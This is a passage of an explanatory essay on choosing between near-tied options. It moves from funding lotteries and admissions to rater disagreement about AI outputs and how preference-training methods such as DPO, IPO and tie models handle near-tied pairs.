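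The choice of outcome measure makes it even harder to detect a real difference. Recording only whether a project led to any publication treats a minor paper and a breakthrough alike. Experiment! was also meant to support daring ideas that might fail, and its grants lasted at most 18 months. Mutz and colleagues observe that the foundation never set out a model of how the scheme would achieve its aims, which leaves evaluators without agreed criteria for success.

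The two groups also differed because the draw favoured early-career researchers, who may have fewer staff to help them turn an idea into a paper within 18 months. If they published as often as the jury's choices, their ideas may have been slightly better, or they may have had stronger reasons to publish quickly. We can't tell from the totals whether either explanation is correct.

Röbbecke and Simon surveyed 123 of the grant holders and found that 70% feared lotteries could lead to the selection of lower-quality projects. The similar publication rates are mild evidence against a collapse in quality. They are not surprising, because the jury had already removed the proposals it considered too weak to fund.

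Wang's comparison of rejected ICLR papers suggests that candidates chosen by lot do worse, since the highest-scored papers did better than a random draw. But the draw had no quality threshold, so it resembles a full lottery more than a choice among near ties.

### Admissions and appointments

Universities could in principle test this more easily than funders, because students on the same course sit the same examinations. Dutch medical schools have admitted some students by weighted lottery and others by selection. Comparing the two groups' dropout rates and grades is misleading, however, if applicants decide whether to go through selection. Those who volunteer for extra tests and interviews may be more determined to become doctors, and might drop out less often even if the school then chose among them at random.

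A fair test would therefore compare students who all applied for selection, some admitted on the school's assessment and others by lot. It would also have to account for the lottery's weights, since a draw that favours some applicants doesn't produce a random sample of the pool.

In the 18th century, the University of Basel chose its rector and professors by lot from lists of three qualified candidates. According to DORA, the aim was to encourage top candidates to apply, because losing a draw would not embarrass them. Katja Rost, Margit Osterloh and their colleague Berger have studied the modern version, which they call "focal random selection". Their experiments measure whether people are willing to compete, which matters if good candidates avoid ordinary contests, but not how well the people chosen later perform.

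A draw that attracted sufficiently better applicants could improve appointments even if it chose less well from any given list than judgement would. Comparing drawn and selected candidates who had all applied under the same rules would miss that benefit. To measure it, an employer would need to compare whole competitions, some with a draw and some without.

### What would a decisive study look like?

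Mutz and colleagues propose adapting the doubly randomized preference trial, in which researchers run a randomised experiment alongside a comparison where participants choose their own treatment. For grants, the jury's decision would replace the participants' choice. A full version for near-tied proposals could work as follows.

1. Reviewers score every proposal, and the funder records the scores.
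2. The funder sets aside the proposals near the funding line and splits them at random into two halves.
3. A panel chooses the winners in one half, and a draw chooses the same number in the other.
4. Assessors who don't know how each applicant was chosen follow all the winners and losers for the same number of years.

Comparing winners picked by the panel with winners drawn by lot would show whether the panel's choices do better. The funder could also test the scores directly among near-tied candidates by checking whether higher-scored winners of the draw did better than lower-scored ones.

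Outcomes for rejected applicants matter because a panel may be good at spotting researchers who would succeed without the money. Its winners would then look impressive, but the funder might achieve more by supporting people whose work depends on the grant. Only a comparison with similar applicants who received nothing can show how much of the winners' success is due to the grant.

Such a study needs about 390 winners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 in each group for a difference of 0.1. Mutz and colleagues suspect that the Volkswagen Foundation's 30 to 40 awards a year were too few for reliable analysis. At that rate, reaching 390 in each group would have taken more than 20 years.

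No realistic trial could prove that drawing lots between near-tied proposals does not lower the quality of the winners. In the earlier example, tossing a coin between two proposals 0.2 points apart lowered expected quality by 0.075 standard deviations. Detecting a loss that small would take about 2,800 winners in each group, even if assessors could measure quality perfectly. The funder should instead decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept and design the trial to rule out anything larger.

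A large agency could do this fairly quickly. The NIH data contain about 3,500 grants a year with percentiles of 20 or better. If NIH had awarded a ninth of these by lot and matched those with an equal number chosen by panels from the same pool, one year's grants would have been enough to detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. The results would have taken several more years to come in.

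## What does rater disagreement say about two near-equal AI outputs?

A developer of language models can show the same two outputs to several raters, or twice to the same rater, within days, whereas it takes years to find out whether a grant panel chose well. Such tests show that raters often disagree about which output is better, especially when the two are close. The right response depends on why they disagree, which can't be determined from the vote alone.

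### How often do human raters agree?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it hired raters to rank several answers to the same prompt. Any two raters agreed on the order of a pair of answers about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Agreement was 77% among raters who had supplied no training data.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite lower agreement rates for two 2023 datasets, 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench. The MT-Bench figure is less worrying than it looks because raters could also call a tie, and guessing among three equally likely verdicts would produce only 33% agreement. Excluding ties, they agreed 81% of the time.

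Newer results depend heavily on the task. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to a sample of 50 questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two large datasets built mostly from real users' requests. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), annotators followed a protocol that listed four things to compare and allowed two kinds of tie. Some of these studies report kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

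| Data | Raters per pair | Agreement | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues, clearly different answers | 2 | 86% | 33 to 50% |
| Feng and colleagues, near-equal answers | 2 | 67% | 33 to 50% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | several | 56% | 50% |
| MultiPref | 4 | kappa 0.27 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | kappa 0.39 | 0 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition* | 3 | kappa 0.71 | 0 |

Agreement averaged over many pairs is weak evidence about near ties. Agreement of 73% could mean that every pair is moderately hard and each rater picks the better output 84% of the time. It could also mean that raters always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

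### Agreement falls as the outputs get closer

Feng and colleagues built an easy set of pairs by having six models of very different ability answer the same question, and a hard set by having a single model write all six answers. Two people judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their agreement was 86% on the easy pairs and 67% on the hard pairs, even though they spent longer on the hard ones (10.4 minutes on average, compared with 7.3).

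*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how strongly raters preferred one answer over another. People compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, and marked one as "much" or "slightly" better, or both as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where the preference had been strong, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where it had been slight. With so few cases, a difference this large could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless thought the slight preferences too unstable to test their models on and kept only the strong ones, so the model tests give no information about near ties.

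*STATe-of-Thoughts* is a counterexample. Its raters agreed on 58% of pairs with a small gap in persuasiveness, 52% with a medium gap and 58% with a large one. But an AI system estimated those gaps, and if its estimates don't match what persuades people, raters may find a pair with a large estimated gap nearly tied.

As with grant panels, raters who agree closely overall can still often disagree about which of two near-equal responses is better. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people judged 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Under the error model used earlier, two such raters would agree on the order of two responses only 65% of the time if the responses differed in quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

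### Three causes of a split vote

Suppose ten raters compare two answers about a headache medicine and split six to four. There are at least three possible reasons.

- **Error.** One answer gives a dangerous dose, and four raters missed it.
- **Different wants.** Both answers are correct, but six raters like a short answer and four like a full one.
- **No preference.** The answers give the same advice in different words, and the raters chose because the form required it.

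Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% vote implies a difference in scores of about 0.4, whether the vote results from a missed danger, a preference for brevity or chance.

Further questions could separate the causes. In the clearest cases, the raters would respond as follows.

| Cause | Asked the same question again | Given more time and the facts | Allowed to call a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
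| Error | Some change their choice | Most move to the better output | Few do |
| Different wants | Nearly all repeat their choice | The split remains | Few do |
| No preference | About half change their choice | The split remains | Most do |

The last column is less useful in practice, because people differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, some annotators never called a tie and one did so for about a quarter of pairs. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), small teams compared AI outputs in seven languages. When asked which output sounded more natural, the Hindi raters called a tie in 2.5% of cases and the French raters in 95.1%. Differences in the outputs may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests the teams had different ideas of what counts as a tie.

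### Do raters want different things?

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters often differ in which output they prefer. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite outputs in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These counts omit pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, and so omit many of the near ties that matter most here.

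The size of these figures does not prove that raters want different things. If four raters each picked the better output 84% of the time and erred independently, they would split on about half of all pairs through error alone. The diverging pairs themselves are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes from 100 such pairs in each dataset and recorded how often each cause applied, allowing several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. Factual and other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one pair, neither answer's length was a mistake, but when the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53.

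The researchers inferred these causes from the outputs and didn't ask the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement will often find length. The three researchers who checked the method agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). Raters clearly often want different things, but the study can't establish that this explains most of their disagreements.

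In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters accept more than one answer instead of forcing a choice. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt went to three raters, who saw three answers and marked each as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing one winner hides answers that are valid from another point of view. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia.

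The 79% is weak evidence for that conclusion. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would still have accepted two or more answers for about 80% of the prompts. Participants' written reasons, some of which appeal to local custom or practical concerns, are better evidence of different points of view.

The study does show that forcing a choice of one winner can mislead. When the researchers picked the answer with the most approvals for each prompt, answer A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times, although B had more approvals in total than A. Random approvals would produce about 56, 31 and 19 wins if ties went to whichever answer came first in the list. So A's apparent lead may come mostly from the rule for breaking ties.

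### Do raters have a preference at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no genuine preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on raters' judgements.) The researchers draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

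In PRISM, a dataset with ratings on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same AI output more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the rater having no preference, 14 to a preference made up on the spot, four to faults in the rating process, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

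These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings lack a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the cases partly by content, counting a changed score as "no preference" where the output contained nothing to have a preference about. Their finding that inconsistency about greetings always meant no preference therefore follows largely from this definition.

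They used a second dataset, PluriHarms, to test the effect of wording. Raters scored how harmful prompts were. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0. That rater presumably had a view on nuclear sabotage, so even an extreme change in score doesn't necessarily mean the rater had no preference.

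Both datasets contain scores rather than choices between two outputs. A rater may give higher scores on a good day and still put any two outputs in the same order, so raters' comparisons are probably more stable than their scores.

### How much can a repeated question reveal?

Asking the same raters again is a good way to detect whether they want different things. If a vote splits 60 to 40 because they have lasting differences in taste, nearly all of them will repeat their choice. If it splits because each rater has a 60% chance of spotting the better output on each independent attempt, only 52% will repeat their choice (0.6² + 0.4²). If raters have no preference and pick at random, 50% will.

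So repeating judgements does little to help distinguish error from indifference when two outputs are nearly tied. It would take almost 5,000 repeated judgements to distinguish a 52% preference from an even split, whereas about 200 different raters could distinguish a 60% vote from an even one. To find out whether a small difference is real, a developer should ask more people instead of asking the same people again.

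A rater's repeated answers can also mislead when they agree. A rater who believes a false claim will prefer the output that contains it every time, so the mistake looks like a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss raters who understand the question differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both will pass the check. Raters who remember their first answer may also repeat it to be consistent.

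The ten returning raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices overall, about as often as two different people agree in several of the datasets above. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but if both held for the same pairs, people would disagree mainly because their own choices vary, with lasting differences in taste mattering little. Testing this would require several raters to judge the same pairs twice.

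### How steady are AI judges?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, called AI judges. These are easy to test because earlier questions don't affect their answers unless someone includes those questions in the prompt. The usual test is to swap the order of the two outputs and check whether the judge still prefers the same one.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small models in *Will the Judge Flip?*, and Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve models of various sizes. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

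| Test | Judges | Verdicts that changed after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues, clearly different answers | 13 | 7 to 28% |
| Feng and colleagues, near-equal answers | 13 | 25 to 57% |
| Shaik and colleagues, answers with a known correct choice | 4 | 31 to 50% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, five criteria in seven languages | 12 | 13 to 69% |

The best judge in Feng's test changed 25% of its verdicts on near-equal answers, while two people disagreed on 33%. The lower figure doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person, because it comes from comparing the judge with itself, while the 33% comes from comparing two different people.

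*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a simple model that helps explain why near ties are so sensitive to order. A judge gives a verdict from −2 to +2, where a positive number favours the output shown first. Let q be its preference for output A and b its preference for the first position. The two verdicts are then

A shown first: q + b

B shown first: −q + b

Let q be A's quality lead over B and b the rater's bias toward the output shown first, with a positive verdict favoring that output. If q = 1 and b = 0.5, the verdict is 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when B does, so A wins both times. If q is only 0.2, the verdicts are 0.7 and 0.3, so whichever output comes first wins. Position decides the winner whenever |b| is larger than |q|, and q is small in a near tie.

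An exact tie can be easier to judge than a near tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called two identical answers a tie in both presentation orders, but order affected their verdicts when one answer included what looked like citations.

Repeating the question is a less reliable test. Shaik and colleagues had their judges always choose the most probable next word, so asking again in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the outputs changed 19 to 47. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, allowed random variation and asked two OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict. The share was about 5% or less for half the questions, but above 20% for more than a quarter. Like people, the judges picked winners when they had little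 reason to, since the average gap when they scored each answer separately was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale.

### Why can a steady judge be wrong?

Yagubyan found that a judge needed 11 votes on average for their majority to match its 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. But that verdict is only what the judge usually prefers. Its preference q has two parts:

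q = difference in quality + the judge's own taste

Swapping the outputs cancels the effect of position, and repeating the question averages out random variation, but neither removes the judge's taste. Suppose A is better by 0.1, but B is longer and the judge's preference for length is worth 0.3. Then q is −0.2, and after enough votes in both orders the judge will reliably choose B. If A were better by 1, the same taste would not change the verdict. So in a near tie, a steady verdict may reflect little except the judge's taste.

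Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference for longer outputs in ten of their twelve AI judges. When one output was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one as better overall 9 percentage points more often than people did. This gap almost disappeared when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that users liked answers that drew on their personal details about as often as answers that did not, but AI judges favoured the personal ones much more than users did.

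The steadiest judge in PRIMEAPE, Claude Sonnet 4, kept 87% of its verdicts when the two outputs were swapped but matched the human label only 61% of the time. Always giving the most common human label would have scored 66%, mainly because people called far more ties than the judges did. In about 5% of all comparisons, the five best judges unanimously chose a winner where the person saw a tie. Agreement among AI judges can therefore reflect a shared preference and give false reassurance. However, only one person labelled each pair, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels.

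A judge's explanation doesn't help much. When people read the explanations for verdicts that contradicted the human label, 87% clearly supported the judge's choice.

Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. In Feng's tests, more consistent judges made fewer errors on questions with known answers. Shaik and colleagues found that verdicts that stayed the same after a swap were correct 60 to 69% of the time, while a judge's first verdict on the other pairs was right about half the time. An unchanged verdict is therefore only weak evidence that the ranking is right, though a changed one is a good reason to distrust it.

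### When does the order mean something?

Ranking two outputs is meaningless if raters have no preference between them. The signs of this are an even vote, raters who often change their choice when they judge the pair again, and many ties where the form allows them. The developer should then record a tie. Collecting more votes wastes money, and using a consistent AI judge to break the tie only replaces the raters' indifference with the judge's preference.

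If one output is better but some raters miss it, there is a correct ranking and the developer is uncertain what it is. More raters will help if their mistakes are independent. If they all overlook the same error, such as a wrong drug dose, the developer needs a pharmacist or a fact-check instead. Until the ranking is settled, recording a six-to-four vote as 60% is more accurate than recording it as a win, because the next stage of training would treat that win like a unanimous one.

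When raters want different things, no single ranking is right for all of them. If some prefer short answers, asking a thousand more raters would measure precisely how many do, but it would not make the short answer better for the others. The developer can keep both outputs as good answers for different users, or make the request specific enough to have one best answer, for example by stating the length. If some raters stick to their choice while others keep changing theirs, the disagreement probably has more than one cause, and the developer should find out what the consistent raters want before treating the rest of the split as noise.

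## What does training do with a near-tied pair?

A funder with one grant left and two nearly tied proposals has to choose one, and can do so with a fair draw, but a developer collecting preference pairs doesn't have to pick a winner. The pairs are evidence about what raters prefer, so "about equally good" is as valid an answer as "A is better". If the rating form forces a choice, the dataset records a winner anyway, and training treats that record as evidence that the winner deserves a higher score.

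The developer can also treat the two outputs equally without a lottery, by entering the pair twice with each output winning once. Tossing a coin for the label would have the same effect on average, but it would add a random preference to the data. A funder doesn't have this option with a grant it can't split.

### From votes to a score gap

In the Bradley–Terry model, let g be A's score minus B's, and let p be the share of raters who prefer A. The model's estimate of that share is σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g). Training looks for the gap that makes the raters' labels most probable, which means maximising

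p·ln σ(g) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this expression is p − σ(g). Training therefore widens the gap while the model's estimate is below the raters' actual share, narrows it while the estimate is above, and stops when the two agree:

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even vote gives a gap of 0, a 60% vote gives 0.41 and a 90% vote gives 2.2. With a single label, p is either 1 or 0 and the formula gives no finite gap. The slope is then 1 − σ(g), which stays positive however large g becomes, so a wider gap always fits the label slightly better, even if the rater chose arbitrarily.

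Asking several raters helps only if the developer keeps the vote count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects reduce the votes to the majority's choice before training, so a 52% vote and a 99% vote become the same label. Even when the developer keeps the count, a small panel can mislead, because three raters with no preference will all agree by chance a quarter of the time.

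### How the penalty weight enlarges the gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preference pairs without first building a reward model. In their method, known as DPO, the language model's own probabilities supply the scores:

score of an output = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the one the model gave the output before this training. The penalty weight β sets how strongly training discourages departures from that starting point. (The full formula has another term, which is the same for both outputs and cancels.) Setting the difference between two such scores equal to the best-fitting gap gives

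change in ln(probability of A / probability of B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

DPO divides the gap by the penalty weight β. A 60% vote gives a gap of 0.41, which becomes 4.1 at β = 0.1 and multiplies A's odds against B by 58.

| Raters who prefer A | Best-fitting score gap | Factor on A's odds against B, β = 0.1 | Same, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 2.3 |
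| 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 81 |
| One label for A | none | no limit | no limit |

The factors look more drastic than they are because they apply to whole texts. If A is 200 words long, making each word about 2% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole text by 58.

Training against a separate reward model has the same effect. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods share the same best solution when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak.

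If B was about as good as A, a model trained to write A nearly every time still answers that prompt about as well as before, though with less variety. The harm comes from how the training affects other prompts. If A happened to be the longer output, the changes that made it more likely may make long answers more likely everywhere.

DPO's weakness shows most clearly when each pair has only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a toy model with three possible answers on one label per pair: a over b, b over c, and a over c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on a, whatever the penalty weight. The penalty is supposed to keep the model near its starting point, but no finite penalty can do that when training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers without limit.

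### What limits the damage in practice

A real language model cannot adjust each pair separately, because all pairs share the same parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest case, a reward model that scores an output as a weighted sum of its features. Fitting this model to preference pairs is a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features.

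Suppose 1,000 near-tied pairs each contain one answer with bullet points and an otherwise similar one without. Raters have no preference and choose at random. Fitted alone, each label would imply an infinite gap, but the weight for bullet points has to fit all 1,000 conflicting labels. If 520 raters chose bullet points, the weight is only 0.08. Shared parameters pool votes on similar pairs, so they provide much of the benefit of a larger panel.

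Pooling does not cancel the noise completely. With 1,000 coin-toss labels, the weight would typically land about 0.06 above or below zero. DPO at β = 0.1 turns that into 0.6, which makes one style nearly twice as likely as the other by chance. Pooling also preserves any consistent lean. If raters who don't care choose the longer answer 55% of the time, more data will only make the estimate of that lean more precise, and DPO at β = 0.1 will raise the longer answer's odds sevenfold.

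A large model can also memorise labels instead of pooling them. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model. A scoring layer with that many weights can fit any labels on 4,096 pairs, as long as the feature differences are linearly independent. Training usually adjusts the features too, so the model can memorise even more pairs.

Early stopping also limits the gap. For a single label, the push on the gap is 1 − σ(g), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 at a gap of 3. If the gap could move freely in small steps, reaching 6 would take about 18 times as long as reaching 3. A developer who goes through the data only once or twice stops well before the gap becomes extreme. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that separate reward models usually underfit such labels, which keeps the gaps finite, and that DPO loses this accidental protection.

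When the data mix clear and near-tied pairs, the same formula gives every pair a starting push of 0.5. The labels on clear pairs tend to agree with one another, so their gaps widen quickly and their pushes shrink, while conflicting labels on near-tied pairs keep the gaps small and the pushes large. Late in training, a near tie with a gap of 0 gets about ten times the push of a clear pair with a gap of 3. Much of the remaining training is then spent fitting labels that contain almost no information about quality.

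### Dropping near ties

The simplest remedy is to leave near ties out. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it used DPO only on pairs in which raters had marked one output as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar quality. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 had a reward model pick the best and worst of several outputs, which avoids near ties from the start. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite both as typical practice in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) and consider this practice wasteful.

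Some tests support the practice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built pairs from outputs at different points in the range of reward scores for a prompt, and reports that pairs with small margins "perform poorly". Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 34.63% of length-adjusted comparisons after training on pairs whose outputs scored two and one standard deviations above the mean, significantly fewer than with wider margins. But none of the choices made the model worse than it was before DPO, so the closer pairs were less useful but not harmful. A gap of one standard deviation is also far from a tie.

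In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs scored by AI judges, into three groups by the difference in score, and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Wider margins produced better models. However, dropping close pairs can remove much of the data, because about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, and in a second dataset of 7,000 pairs, had scores less than one point apart.

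Dropping near ties also doesn't make the model neutral about them, because clear pairs give it no examples of differences that don't matter. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model with DPO on clear pairs only, then checked how it ranked new pairs of translations that were nearly equal by construction. For most of these, the model's implied probability of preferring one translation over the other was close to 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the score gaps averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 5 implies a preference of more than 99%. The average was near zero only because strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled.

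### Soft labels and margins

If several raters have judged a pair, the developer can train on the share who chose each output, called a soft label, instead of on a winner. The best gap is then the finite one from the table. Soft labels cost more because the developer has to pay several raters for each pair, and with shared parameters the money may be better spent on new pairs with one rater each. Soft labels are most valuable for pairs that have few similar pairs to pool with.

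A developer with only one label per pair can add an imaginary vote for each side. One real vote for A then becomes two out of three, which gives a finite gap of 0.69. But when the penalty is as weak as β = 0.1, that gap still multiplies A's odds by about 1,000, so softening the label doesn't help much.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes robust DPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for an assumed rate of wrong labels. A single rate for the whole dataset suits careless clicking better than near ties, because the error rate is close to 50% on near-tied pairs and close to zero on clear ones.

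Margins use the rater's judgment of how large the difference is. Training subtracts a margin m from the gap before calculating the probability, with a large m for "much better" and zero for "slightly better". At a gap of 0, a pair with a margin of 2 gets a push of 0.88 and a pair with no margin gets 0.5. Clear pairs therefore count for more, especially early in training. But a pair with only one label still has no finite best gap, so a margin only changes how fast the gap grows.

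### Giving ties a probability of their own

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties more than 50 years ago. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(g − α), P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

In Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes a tie's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This keeps A's odds of beating B the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, which Rao and Kupper's model does not. Chen and colleagues set both models so that two equally good outputs tie half the time (α = 1.10 for Rao–Kupper), which gives the following probabilities.

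| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

In both, a tie is most probable at a gap of 0. A pair with one "tie" label therefore has a finite best gap, and training moves the gap back towards zero whenever it drifts away. Plain DPO doesn't do this for a pair with a single winner.

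Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on two translation tasks and one summarising task. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the higher-scored translation as the winner, made the results worse at nearly every level of drift from the starting model.

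With either tie model, the same tied pairs did not cause this harm. The resulting models did about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the starting model. The Rao–Kupper version also learned to recognise ties. At β = 0.1, it correctly labelled 72% of tied pairs and 75% of clear ones, compared with 33% and 87% for DPO trained on clear pairs alone.

Training with a tie model reduced drift but did not produce better translations or summaries than the best DPO runs. Less drift can still be useful, since a model picks up unwanted habits by drifting. But the translation ties came from an automatic metric, and the summary ties came from the score gaps of an earlier DPO model. Human raters call ties much less consistently, as the comparison of Hindi and French raters showed, so a fixed threshold may fit them less well. A tie model also helps only with pairs labelled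 as ties, because a forced choice on a near tie still enters the data as a win.

### Limiting what one label can do

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, changes the target instead of the labels. Let h be the change in ln(probability of A / probability of B) since the start of training. For a pair in which A won, IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the penalty weight. The target is finite, and training pulls h back if it overshoots. At τ = 0.1 it is 5, so A's odds against B rise by a factor of 148 and no further. A stronger penalty lowers the target. In the toy example with three answers, IPO stayed near its starting point when the penalty was strong, while DPO ignored it.

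If a pair has several labels, the opposing targets average out to

h = (2p − 1) / (2τ)

IPO then changes the odds much less than DPO does at the same penalty weight. A 60% vote multiplies A's odds by 2.7 under IPO and by 58 under DPO. For a 90% vote, the factors are 55 and 3.5 billion. IPO caps the factor at 148, but a single forced label on a near tie still reaches that cap, just as a single label on a clear pair does.

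### When near ties turn out to be useful

One reason to keep near ties is that, if the Bradley–Terry model is right, their labels carry the most information about the score gap. When raters prefer A with probability p, the information in one label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A label adds less information when the developer could already predict it.

How much a label helps set the reward model's weights also depends on how much the two outputs differ. Two paraphrases of the same answer have nearly identical features, so a choice between them reveals little. But if one answer is shorter and the other has an extra example, an even split among raters shows how much extra length they will accept to get the example. A clear win for an output that is better in every way does not show this trade-off. Near ties between outputs with different strengths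 are therefore worth keeping, if training records them as close.

Paraphrases can even do harm by changing which output ranks first. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited data and a separate score for every output, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their average chance of beating the others. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%. B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so B ranks first. Adding two paraphrases of A that tie with it lowers A's average to 55%, but lowers B's to 52.5% because B now faces three versions of A. A now ranks above B, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

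*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping small-gap pairs and dropping the rest, the opposite of the Llama 3 rule. The two conflict partly because they define the gap differently. This paper measures it by how strongly a model already trained on preferences favours the winner. Raters may agree completely about a pair for which this gap is small, and the model has the most left to learn from such pairs. Pairs on which the raters themselves disagree are a separate case. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that most selection methods treat a pair's value as a property of the data and overlook the model and the training objective.

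Pang and colleagues show that the training objective matters. They suspect that near ties harm DPO because it controls only the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities. Training can widen that ratio by making both outputs less likely, as long as the rejected output's probability falls faster. This can easily happen by accident when the outputs share most of their wording, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

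Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the clear pairs first, from the widest margin to the narrowest. It then uses the 7,387 closest pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred output and ignores the other one. The table compares MixDPO with other remedies on the base version of Llama-3-8B. SelectiveDPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), drops the pairs on which a model's DPO loss is high. AI judges decided all the comparisons.

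| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
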